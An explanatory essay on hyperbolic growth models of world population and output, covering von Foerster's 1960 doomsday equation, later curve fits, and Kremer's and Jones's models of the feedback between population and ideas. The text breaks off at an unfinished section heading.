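# Hyperbolic growth models of world history and what they imply for AI-driven research

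## Hyperbolic growth and the 1960 doomsday equation

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the growing quantity gets bigger. A population or an economy on such a path doubles in less and less time, and the equation for it reaches infinity at a definite date. World population and world output both seem to have followed something like this path for thousands of years, until some point in the twentieth century. Economists explain the pattern by a feedback loop between people and ideas, and some of them now ask whether AI systems that do research could restart it. The best-known forecast based on the pattern dates from 1960, when three members of an electrical engineering department in Illinois calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

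The evidence comes from long-run estimates of population and of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses a compilation of population data that starts at 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE and ends at 8.062 billion in 2023. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that scholars have estimated GWP back to 1 CE, and in one case back to a million years BCE, but that population and living standards quickly become uncertain further back in time.

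The acceleration in population growth is large enough that even considerable error in the early population estimates would not hide it. On Yakovenko's fit, the population doubled about every 1,900 years between 10,000 and 3000 BCE. Had it continued at that pace, there would be some 200 million people today. By 1962 it was growing at about 2.1% a year, a rate that doubles a population in 33 years. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (Golosovsky, 2010) identifies this as the highest rate on record.

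### The equation

Write y for population or output. Under exponential growth y rises by the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes the same time. The hyperbolic model lets the growth rate depend on y itself:

growth rate = s × y^B

The constant s scales the growth rate, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly size feeds back on growth. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, a world twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate; when B is 0.5, it grows at 1.41 times the rate. Some authors, including Yakovenko, reserve the word "hyperbolic" for B = 1, but with any positive B, size reaches infinity in a finite time.

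The reason is in the solution. The growth rate times the level gives the amount that y adds each year, s × y^(1+B), and integrating that gives

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting level and t the number of years since the start. The bracket begins positive and shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, y is infinite. This happens after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start, and mathematicians call the date a finite-time singularity. No real population or economy can get there, so the equation has to stop being true at some earlier time. It gives no hint of when.

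Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, and Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. With that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. The next doublings take 13.0, 8.9, 6.1 and 4.1 years, and so on. This infinite series adds up to 19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683), or about 41 years, so the curve diverges around 2060. Exponential growth at the pace of 2000–2019 would by then have multiplied output by about four and a half.

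On the hyperbolic curve, output doubles five more times by 2054, when it is 32 times its 2019 level and growing at about 30% a year, a common threshold for what economists call explosive growth. All the remaining doublings happen in the last six years.

This calculation leaves out two parts of Roodman's full model. Depreciation, the wearing out of what people have built, subtracts a constant amount from the growth rate, and in a small enough economy it can exceed s × y^B, so that output shrinks. Random shocks also alter the path of growth. Roodman imagines an epidemic or a change in climate that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. With both included, and fitted to the whole record since 10,000 BCE, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the divergence. So a reasonable change of method moves the date by more than a decade.

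A positive B also implies that people interact in ways that affect population growth. Suppose that the populations of two islands each grow exponentially at 1% a year. Their combined population also grows at 1%, even if the islanders have no contact, so exponential growth doesn't require interaction. Under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, however, two equal islands that become one society grow twice as fast as each did alone. As Roodman points out in his account of the 1960 paper, size can have that effect only through something that people do to or for each other, and the paper proposes a specific kind of interaction.

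### Coalitions against nature

*Doomsday* (1960), a paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, begins with the way biologists usually model a growing population. More individuals mean more competition for food and easier hunting for predators, so growth per head falls as numbers rise. If it falls in a straight line, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve and levels off at a ceiling. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes roughly follow this curve.

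The three authors accepted that the argument holds for creatures that cannot communicate. In game theory terms, such creatures play a game of all against all, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate can form coalitions. If these grow into a single coalition that includes everyone, the game has only two players, the population and nature, and each additional person may strengthen the human side. Growth per head could then rise with population. The authors tentatively supposed that it rises as a weak power of population, which is the hyperbolic equation written in different symbols, and looked for data.

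They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, in encyclopaedias, almanacs and similar compilations, and then threw out any that looked like copies of one another. (They also left the 1958 figure out of the calculation.) A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date, 0.14 × 10^11 on the constant on top and 0.009 on the exponent. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. An exponent of 0.99 on the time remaining corresponds to B = 1.01, so the dependence on size turned out not to be weak at all: the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people.

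The day of the month should be taken less seriously than the year. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko treats the choice of day as a joke. Roodman finds it unclear how anyone made this estimate in the age of the slide rule. He guesses that the authors first chose a date somewhat informally, then fitted the other two constants while holding it fixed. If he is right, the printed error margins are hard to interpret.

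To show that the date was stable, von Foerster and colleagues asked what earlier forecasters could have predicted with the same formula. Using the evidence available to them, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the doomsday date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The convergence is slower than these figures suggest, because the time left before the date was also shrinking. As a share of that time, the error was roughly a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and an eighth for Napoleon. Extended backwards, the curve gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first solitary human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues offered this extrapolation as fun and remarked that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning somewhere along the way, so they knew that the formula had a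 limited range at the early end.

They were bolder about extending the equation into the future. Food supply had kept up with population through several technological revolutions and more than a hundred generations, and they expected it to do so for at least three more. They concluded that the pessimists who feared famine were wrong and that people would instead be "squeezed to death". As a remedy they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, to hold the birth rate at about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family.

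The 1960 paper did not test the coalition argument separately. It cited cities, mass communication and the build-up of social organisation as signs that humans cooperate on a growing scale, and otherwise relied on the equation's fit to support the mechanism. A good fit shows that growth sped up in step with population, but many different mechanisms could produce that pattern.

### The letters and the replies

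*Science* printed two batches of letters about the 1960 paper in 1961, including *Doomsday* by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) in March. Mathematicians and demographers called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), an essay adapted from The Conversation. Umpleby (1990), in *The scientific revolution in demography*, records that von Foerster and his colleagues answered both batches and returned to the subject in 1962 with a note titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They conceded nothing on the mathematics or the conclusion.

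How seriously they meant it is still unclear. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that von Foerster wrote the replies alone but signed them with all three names. He took one letter for an attack and sent in a withering rebuttal, which he had to rewrite in a hurry when the journal told him the letter was a joke. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine reported soon after publication that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population but wanted to dramatise where any fast-multiplying population ends up.

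The absurdity of an infinite population is a weaker objection to the equation than it seems. Everyone, including the authors, knew that population could not become infinite. That proves the equation must fail before 2026, but not whether it fails in 1961 or in 2020. A line under the paper's title also made the prediction conditional: the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. The outcome alone cannot refute such a conditional. But the body of the paper also made forecasts that the following decades could test. The authors wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that they had considerable confidence in three more generations of adequate technology.

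### How the forecast fared

The table compares the values of the 1960 equation with United Nations estimates of world population in each year, rounded to the nearest hundred million.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual relative to equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 5% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

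The equation has only three constants and was fitted to encyclopaedia figures, so staying within 8% of the actual population for thirty years is a good record. According to SciTechDaily's essay, it outperformed most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed in his *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the equation in 1994, the halfway point, while SciTechDaily's essay says it fell behind from around 1993. The disagreement is minor, because the two lines cross at about that time and the exact year depends on whose population figures one uses.

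The equation's run of accurate predictions makes it look better than it was, though. Its central claim is that the growth rate is proportional to population and therefore always rises. For 1962 the formula gives growth of 1.5% a year, but the true rate peaked that year at 2.1%. The true rate then fell steadily while the formula's rate climbed, reaching 2.7% by 1990. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. The level of population therefore kept agreeing with the equation for about three decades after the growth rate had stopped rising with population. Anyone who judged the model by its levels in 1985 would have called it a success. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to world output and judges it by how close the latest points lie to the line could make the same mistake.

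After 2000 the gap between predicted and actual population became very large. Moving the singularity to the late end of its error range, with the other constants unchanged, does not close the gap, since the equation still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020.

UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reported that 13 November 2026 had passed without the predicted catastrophe, and cited the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on the growth peak of the early 1960s. World population was about 8.3 billion. The United Nations expects it to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. The UA.News report described the forecast as one of exponential growth, which would have been a far milder claim than hyperbolic growth. Even at a constant 2.1% a year from 1962, three billion people would have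 become between 11 and 12 billion by 2026, more than the actual population.

The acceleration ended because fertility fell. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" had recommended a cut of that size, but the fall happened without the "peoplo-stat" it proposed.

Two assessments from 2026, both reported in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article, seem about right. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says that the model matches the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science*, says that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Birchenall's point also applies to output, because a hyperbola can fit several centuries of data accurately without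 showing when the conditions that produced it will end.

### Later fits, and what their makers saw in the singularity

Several physicists accepted the hyperbolic curve but not the infinity it predicts. They interpreted the date at which a fitted hyperbola diverges as marking a change of regime, much as a diverging quantity in physics can mark the point where a material changes state.

Sergey Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, a report to the Club of Rome, made growth proportional to the square of world population, and put this down to the exchange of information through language. To remove the infinity he changed the formula for the number of people added per year, in Golosovsky's summary, to

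dN/dt = C / ((t_c − t)² + τ²)

where t_c is the singularity date and τ is about 45 years, roughly a generation. Long before t_c the extra term hardly matters and the curve is the old hyperbola. Close to t_c it takes over and caps the yearly increase. With the 1960 constant for C, the cap works out at about 89 million people a year and the population levels off at about 12.6 billion, a little above the 10 to 12 billion that Kapitza himself expected. He saw in the singularity the moment when the pace of historical change runs into the length of a human life. Golosovsky objects that the equation is hard to justify, and that it leaves the reasons for the peak obscure. That seems fair: τ puts the peak in by hand.

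Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with the singularity fixed in turn at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents on the time remaining of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He takes all three as close enough to 1 to support the simple hyperbola. The fits also show that such data constrain the date only loosely, since moving it by twenty years changes the exponent only modestly. Roodman adds that the later curve fitters, including Kapitza and Andrey Korotayev, do not describe their methods precisely and evidently give no standard errors.

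Yakovenko tests for hyperbolic growth by plotting one divided by the population against time. If growth is hyperbolic with B = 1, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. The data before 1700 lie on a different, much shallower line, so in his view the 1960 paper was wrong to fit a single hyperbola to two thousand years of data. Newer reconstructions of ancient population account for some of the difference between the two analyses. The 1960 equation gives about 95 million people for the year 1 and Yakovenko's fit gives about 190 million, but both give about 580 million for 1700.

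After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko fits the bend with a formula from quantum physics for two curves that approach each other without crossing. The formula replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. This forecast already looks too low, because the population has reached about 8.3 billion and is still growing. However, he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations.

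Golosovsky thinks the transition is over. Population growth and the growth of output per head above subsistence both peaked in the 1960s, when the world population was about three billion, and the turn was sharp. He interprets this as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like freezing, and identifies the new state with globalisation. The simultaneous peaks are real, and any theory of the slowdown should explain them. The rest of his argument is an analogy, and his main indicator of the new state is the share of Europeans who live in the European Union or its predecessors.

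Korotayev and his co-authors Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina went furthest towards explaining what caused hyperbolic growth. They wrote two linked equations instead of fitting population alone. In these equations, population grows faster when each person produces a larger surplus over subsistence, and the surplus grows faster when there are more people to invent things. The solution goes to infinity at a finite date, as the 1960 formula does. When they added literacy, which in their model slows population growth as it spreads, population levelled off while the surplus kept growing exponentially. They took the central assumption, that more people means faster technical progress, from the economist Michael Kremer, who had put into mathematical form an argument that Simon Kuznets and others made decades earlier.

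## How population and ideas feed each other

*Population Change and Aggregate Output* (Kuznets, 1960) appeared in the same year as the doomsday paper, but its argument does not rely on a coalition against nature. If a certain fraction of people can make important discoveries, a population twice as large contains twice as many such people. Kuznets wrote about the rising number of "geniuses", as Roodman reports, and pointed out that everyone can benefit from their discoveries. He also expected each of them to achieve more in a larger population. He took the concentration of innovation in cities as a sign that larger populations bring closer intellectual contact and finer specialisation.

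The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population pressure drives technical change. When a population outgrows what its existing methods can support, people have to adopt more productive ones, for example by leaving fields fallow for less time. Kuznets's argument depends instead on the number of possible discoverers. If two equal islands became one society, that number would double while the amount of land per person stayed the same, so progress would speed up under Kuznets's argument but not under Boserup's.

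Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, sided with Kuznets. He argued that if hardship made people innovate, they should have innovated less as they grew richer, yet incomes and the pace of technical change rose together. This objection works well for the past few centuries but is weaker for earlier ones, when incomes barely rose. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, cites evidence that the real wage in England was nearly the same in 1800 as in 1300.

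### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Kuznets's argument depends on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. A field is rival because if one family plants it, another cannot. The knowledge that clover improves the soil is nonrival because any number of families can use it at once. Discovering it also takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A larger population therefore finds more ideas, and each person can use all of them. If ideas were rival, twice as many people would make twice as many discoveries but would have to divide them among twice as many users.

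Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built this property into the theory of economic growth. He described technology as nonrival but partially excludable, meaning that its owner can to some extent keep others from using it. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends* (Grinin, Markov and Korotayev, 2014) gives the early example of ironworking, a monopoly that the Hittite kingdom in Asia Minor guarded in the second millennium BC. The technique spread anyway, and brought better ploughing, cheap weapons and larger towns to societies that had not invented it.

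Nonrivalry also produces increasing returns. A farming society with twice the land, workers and tools can produce twice as much by copying what it already does, without having to invent farming again. If its knowledge improves as well, output more than doubles.

Romer nevertheless concluded that a large population is not enough to generate growth. In his model, the growth rate depends on the stock of human capital, roughly the skills people have acquired. Population size is at best a proxy for the number of people who can invent.

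### Acceleration without a singularity

The demographer Ronald Lee combined both halves of the loop in one model in 1988. In his model, natural resources are fixed, population grows faster when output per person is higher, and technology improves faster when population is larger. Kremer attributes the effect of population on technology in this model to Boserup and Roodman attributes it to Kuznets, but the equation is the same either way.

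Lee made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If growth starts at 1% a year, stays steady during each doubling and rises by one percentage point after it, the first four doublings take about 69, 35, 23 and 17 years. These times are proportional to the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which has no finite total, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. If each doubling instead doubles the growth rate, the first four take about 69, 35, 17 and 9 years, and infinitely many fit into 139 years.

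Lee's model accelerates forever without reaching a singularity, as Roodman points out. An economist can accept that population and ideas feed each other and still reject the singularity, because it depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to population size. Kuznets and Boserup made their arguments in words and did not specify the strength of that response.

### Kremer's derivation

Kremer kept the loop but used a standard economic equation for production, and this brought the singularity back. Output Y depends on technology A, population P and land T:

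Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

The labour exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. Kremer holds land, T, fixed at 1. With α = 2/3, doubling the population raises output by a factor of 1.59, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

The next step comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person is above a certain level, births exceed deaths and population grows. Below that level it shrinks. Call the level m, for subsistence, although it may be higher than people need for bare survival and may differ between countries. Income per person is Y/P, or A / P^(1−α). If population adjusts at once until this equals m, then

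P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

and the growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. With α = 2/3 this multiplier is 3, so technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people at the same income. In Kremer's table, world population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1. On his assumptions, technology needed to improve only about three and a half times in those ten thousand years.

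Technology in turn depends on people. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that inventions raise technology by a percentage of its current level. (In a footnote he credits the same view to Ted Baxter, a sitcom character who planned six children in the hope that one would solve the population problem.) Write k for research productivity per person:

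growth rate of A = k × P

Now combine the two growth rates:

growth rate of P = (k / (1−α)) × P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Von Foerster and his students had found the same proportionality by fitting a curve, and Kremer derived it from assumptions about farming, fertility and invention.

So long as ideas spread between countries, even slowly, the population that matters for a country's technology is everyone whose ideas can reach it. The equation therefore doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, as Kremer notes, but it can use technologies that people all over the world invented.

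Very poor people may invent little, which poses a harder problem for the model. More people on the same land means lower incomes, and if poverty reduces invention enough, a larger population could make fewer discoveries in total. Kremer calculates that, with α = 2/3, a sudden increase in population reduces total discovery only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Even then, the long-run result still holds in his model, because population grows in response to better technology. Income therefore stays at m as the number of people rises, and nobody's research productivity falls.

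### A general formula for the scale exponent

The simple model assumes that twice as many people make exactly twice as much progress, and that existing knowledge helps with new discoveries by exactly the right amount to keep the percentage growth rate steady. Jones proposed a more general idea production function, which Kremer also analyses. Leaving out a constant, it is

change in A = A^φ × P^λ

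The exponent λ measures how research output responds to the number of people. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. A value below 1 allows for some people making the same discoveries as others. A value above 1 fits Kuznets's view that people invent more when they have more colleagues.

The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. At φ = 1, a fixed number of people raises technology by the same percentage every year, as in Kremer's simple model. Between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant. At 0, a fixed number of people adds the same absolute amount each year. Below 0, earlier discoveries make new ones harder.

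To get the scale exponent, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology is P^λ / A^(1−φ). In a Malthusian economy, technology is proportional to P^(1−α), because a larger population can live at income m only with better technology. Substituting this for A gives a growth rate proportional to P^λ / P^((1−φ)(1−α)). Population grows at a fixed multiple of that rate, so

B = λ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

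More inventors speed up growth through λ. The second term is the drag from past progress. Its size depends on 1 − φ, which measures how much harder it gets to sustain a given percentage growth rate as technology improves, and on 1 − α, which measures how much technology has to improve to support each 1% increase in population.

With α = 2/3, λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, B is 1 − 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.83. The table shows other cases, all with α = 2/3.

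| λ | φ | B | Effect of a doubled population on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | × 1.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | × 1.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.58 | × 1.50 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.00 | × 1.00 |

With λ = 1, the acceleration disappears only when φ falls to −2. Population growth can still be hyperbolic when ideas get considerably harder to find, because each improvement in technology supports many more potential inventors. If production also uses capital that people can build up, only land's share of output creates the drag. Kremer calculates that with a land share of 10%, even φ = 0 gives B = 0.9.

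According to Jones, B is positive only if the effect of new ideas outweighs the diminishing returns to a fixed supply of land. Otherwise, technology still improves and population still grows, but income per person never takes off and there is no industrial revolution.

The formula also allows technology to accelerate regardless of population size. Setting λ to 0 and φ to 4 gives B = 1, just as in the simple model. Kremer rejects this combination on modern evidence. With φ = 4, doubling the level of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. He concludes that φ is at most 1, so a B close to 1 requires λ to be about 1 or higher. Kremer finds it possible but implausible that φ was near 4 until recently and then fell, given how much more systematic science has become.

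He also solves for both exponents, getting φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, by setting B = 1 and assuming that technology in modern research economies grows steadily at 2% a year and population at 1%. These values are sensitive to B. With Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55, the same calculation gives φ = 0.67 and λ = 0.66, which would mean that extra inventors get in each other's way instead of helping each other.

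### Fertility and the rewards for inventors

Jones extended the model in a paper he circulated in 1999 and published in 2001. He dropped two of Kremer's simplifications: people in his model choose how many children to have, and the fraction who work on new ideas can change.

Each person divides their time between work and raising children. At very low wages, people spend most of their income on subsistence. As wages rise, subsistence takes a smaller share, and people have more children. At higher wages, time spent raising children costs more in lost earnings, so people have fewer. Death rates fall as consumption rises. Population growth therefore speeds up with income at first and later slows.

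The number of inventors depends on the share of output that society pays them. Workers move to whichever occupation pays better, so if inventors receive 5% of output, 5% of the workforce ends up looking for ideas. Jones calls this share a measure of property rights, which he takes to include prizes and royal patronage as well as patents.

Jones starts the simulation in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people, and uses λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and a labour exponent of 2/3. When he holds the inventors' share at 0.5%, the loop alone produces thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by an industrial revolution. But the simulated population is systematically too high. To match the historical figures exactly, he lets the inventors' share change from one period to the next. He sets it at 5% for the twentieth century. In periods when population would still grow too fast with no new ideas, he lowers productivity,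 as war or plague might.

In the simulated economy, the number of new ideas per year is about 110,000 times higher in the twentieth century than between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. The table splits this increase into three factors that multiply together. All figures are relative to that earliest period.

| Source of the increase | 1500–1900 | Twentieth century |
|---|---|---|
| Larger population | × 38 | × 108 |
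| Earlier knowledge | × 2.6 | × 4.2 |
| Greater rewards for inventors | × 39 | × 245 |
| All three together | × 3,800 | × 110,000 |

A 110,000-fold increase is almost 17 doublings. Rewards for inventors account for about eight of them, population for seven and earlier knowledge for two. Population and rewards contributed almost equally until 1900, after which rewards contributed more. In the 1999 version, Jones calls rewards "the single most important factor" in the transition to modern growth. In the abstract of the journal version, *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), he adds "arguably".

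"Arguably" is the right word, because Jones infers the rewards instead of measuring them. He calculates what the inventors' share would have to be for the simulated population to match the real one. That number therefore includes the effect of anything else that made people more inventive, such as printing, schooling or the scientific method. Some results are also hard to believe. The share is zero for every period from 500 BC to AD 600, so the simulation has no discoveries during Archimedes' lifetime or when the Chinese began making paper. It seems safer to read the factor of 245 as the combined effect of everything that raised the output of ideas apart from population and earlier knowledge.

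Jones concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least with his parameter values, but its timing was not. When he keeps the inventors' share at its nineteenth-century level forever, the takeoff comes more than 300 years later. Roodman's simulations suggest that whether a takeoff happens at all may depend on the starting point. He models population, technology, capital and skills together, and lets each wear out over time. In two runs that differ by about 0.3% in the starting level of everything except population, one economy explodes around 1800 and the other stays in a poverty trap.

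Jones's simulation is less successful after 2000. Population growth in the model peaks around 2025, about sixty years later than it actually did, and the simulated population levels off at more than 25 billion. Jones warns readers not to take the model's predictions for the future seriously.

### What the result depends on

In these models, growth is hyperbolic only if ideas are nonrival, the population is Malthusian, and the number of inventors rises in proportion to population. The evidence for each assumption is different.

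Nonrivalry is hard to dispute, but an idea helps only the people it reaches. Nobody in the Andes in 1000 BC could use Chinese bronze-casting. World population therefore overstates the number of people who were effectively inventing for one another, especially further back in time. Kremer used this isolation to test whether larger societies progressed faster, by comparing societies that had no contact with each other.

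Jones supports the Malthusian assumption with some old wage comparisons. Records from Athens in 328 BC imply wages roughly equal to those in fifteenth-century Britain. A list of more than a thousand prices from the Roman Empire in AD 302 implies wages at least as high as those in France in 1790. Comparisons between such distant times and places are rough, but they suggest that two thousand years of better technology mainly increased the population rather than living standards.

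The loop eventually undermines the assumption that income stays at subsistence. With α = 2/3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep it there. If technology improves by more than 0.7% a year, population has to grow by more than 2.1%, which is faster than it grew at its peak in the 1960s. In Kremer's fuller model, population adjusts at a limited speed, so incomes rise once technology improves fast enough. He then assumes that people with high incomes have fewer children, which Jones's model also implies.

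The assumption that the number of inventors is proportional to population is the weakest of the three. In Jones's simulation, the share of people who work on ideas rises about 1,500-fold. Kremer argues that institutions can make research productivity vary a great deal without breaking the long-run link, as long as the variation is unrelated to population. But the two could well be related. Jones observes that better property rights produce more ideas when there are more people to respond to them. If large populations also tended to develop better institutions, a fitted value of B would include the effect of those institutions as well as the number of inventors.

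We can't settle these questions from a hyperbolic curve alone, because different kinds of feedback can produce the same shape. Grinin and colleagues argue from fossil data that the diversity of life has also grown hyperbolically. They attribute this growth to a feedback that involves no invention, between the number of species and the complexity of the communities those species form.

### Land, crops and climate

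Kremer's fixed supply of land leads to another objection. Premodern populations also grew because people settled new land, acquired new crops or enjoyed a better climate. Farming spread only after the last ice age, and maize and potatoes from the Americas later fed growing numbers of people in Europe, Africa and China. With land back in the equation, population is

P = T × (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

so twice as much usable land supports twice as many people without any invention. A model in which T never changes counts this growth as technical progress.

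The effect could be substantial, but technology would still explain part of the growth. In Kremer's table, population rises 225-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800. If usable land had tripled over that period, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would account for about a fifth of the growth, measured in doublings. Technology would then have had to improve by a factor of 4.2 instead of 6.1.

The best reply is that new land and better climate do not easily explain why growth accelerated. A new continent or a warmer climate raises the number of people the world can support, and growth stops when population reaches the new limit. But in Kremer's table the growth rate rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BC to 0.45% in the late eighteenth century. Discoveries of land and improvements in climate would have had to come faster and faster to produce that, and there is no obvious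 reason why they should have, whereas the loop between population and ideas gives a reason for growth to accelerate.

Many of the windfalls also depended on ideas. People in Mexico bred maize from a wild grass over thousands of years, and Europeans needed ocean-going ships and navigation to reach it. Once they had brought it back, any farmer with a suitable climate could grow it. In this sense the exchange of crops after 1492 resembles two islands becoming one society, which the theory predicts will speed up growth.

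This reply doesn't work for climate, because people did not end the ice age. Within a few thousand years of its end, several separate regions had taken up farming, which looks more like a response to a shared change in conditions than the result of a slowly growing number of inventors. The first great acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for the loop than the later ones. New crops are also a problem, even if ideas made them possible. They spread across the Old World when its population was already larger than ever before, so if their effect was partly luck, growth looks more dependent on population than it was.

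## Testing the loop against the historical record

If technology improves faster when there are more people, the growth rate of world population should have risen as population grew. Among societies that had no contact with each other, the larger ones should also have advanced further. Kremer tested both predictions in 1993. Roodman later retested the first with a more careful statistical model, applied mainly to output. Both found that growth rises with size, but their estimates of the scale exponent B differ by a factor of about two.

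### Growth rates and population levels

Kremer's population series divides the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods, which shrink from 700,000 years to ten. The figures before 10,000 BC come from Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates. Those for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the later ones come mainly from the United Nations. The atlas relies on archaeology and anthropology for the period before 200 BC, and on historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses from then on.

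For each period, he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. If B is 1, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin. If technology improves at a pace independent of population, the line should be flat.

In the fitted line, annual population growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for every extra billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and the line passes almost exactly through the origin. For the 1900 population of 1.625 billion, it predicts growth of 0.85% a year. The actual rate over the next two decades was 0.83%. Leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly changes the slope. Three other population series give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, although one has only five data points. The relationship also appears within Europe, China and India separately.

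Kremer considered several ways in which bad data might have produced this result. If the population estimate for 1400 is too low, growth from 1400 to 1500 will look too fast, and a small population will appear to precede rapid growth, which is the opposite of the prediction. Random errors like this make the relationship harder to find. A bias shared by the people who compiled the estimates would be more serious, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would not have favored Kremer's result. If they filled any gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, that would also have made the relationship harder to find.

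The unequal periods cause another problem, because average growth over twenty years is noisier than average growth over a thousand. Kremer checked that the errors shrank with the length of the period, and gave long periods more weight. With these weights, the effect of population is statistically significant in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. Without them, it loses significance in samples that end during the decline of the Roman Empire, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, or between 1600 and 1650.

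The Industrial Revolution does not account for all of the acceleration, because population growth was already speeding up before it. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got B = 1.03 (standard error 0.08). Using only data up to 1960, before population growth began to slow, he got 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Without the weights, the two estimates became 1.43 and 0.91. He advised readers to treat all four estimates cautiously, because a fairly wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

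A positive slope is also weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. If a population's growth rate rises over time, for whatever reason, the population will tend to grow fastest when it is largest. Kremer replies that few other variables could explain the pattern. The calendar year has almost no explanatory power, because it rises steadily while population growth rose faster and faster. An exponential function of time can explain the growth rates as well as population does, but he could think of few economic variables that grew exponentially over the whole period. The evidence rules out constant growth and makes some rival explanations implausible, but it leaves open whether the number of inventors was the cause.

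The line also fits the distant past very badly. If the population starts at Kremer's 4 million in 10,000 BC and grows according to his slope of 0.524 with no shocks, it reaches only about 5.3 million by 1500, while his table has 425 million. The regression can still fit well overall because it minimises errors in percentage points. For 5000 BC the slope gives growth of 0.003% a year, and the recorded rate is 0.034%. That error of 0.03 percentage points is tiny next to the errors in the twentieth century, but a tenfold error in the growth rate compounds into a very large error in population over thousands of years.

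### Shocks that feed into later growth

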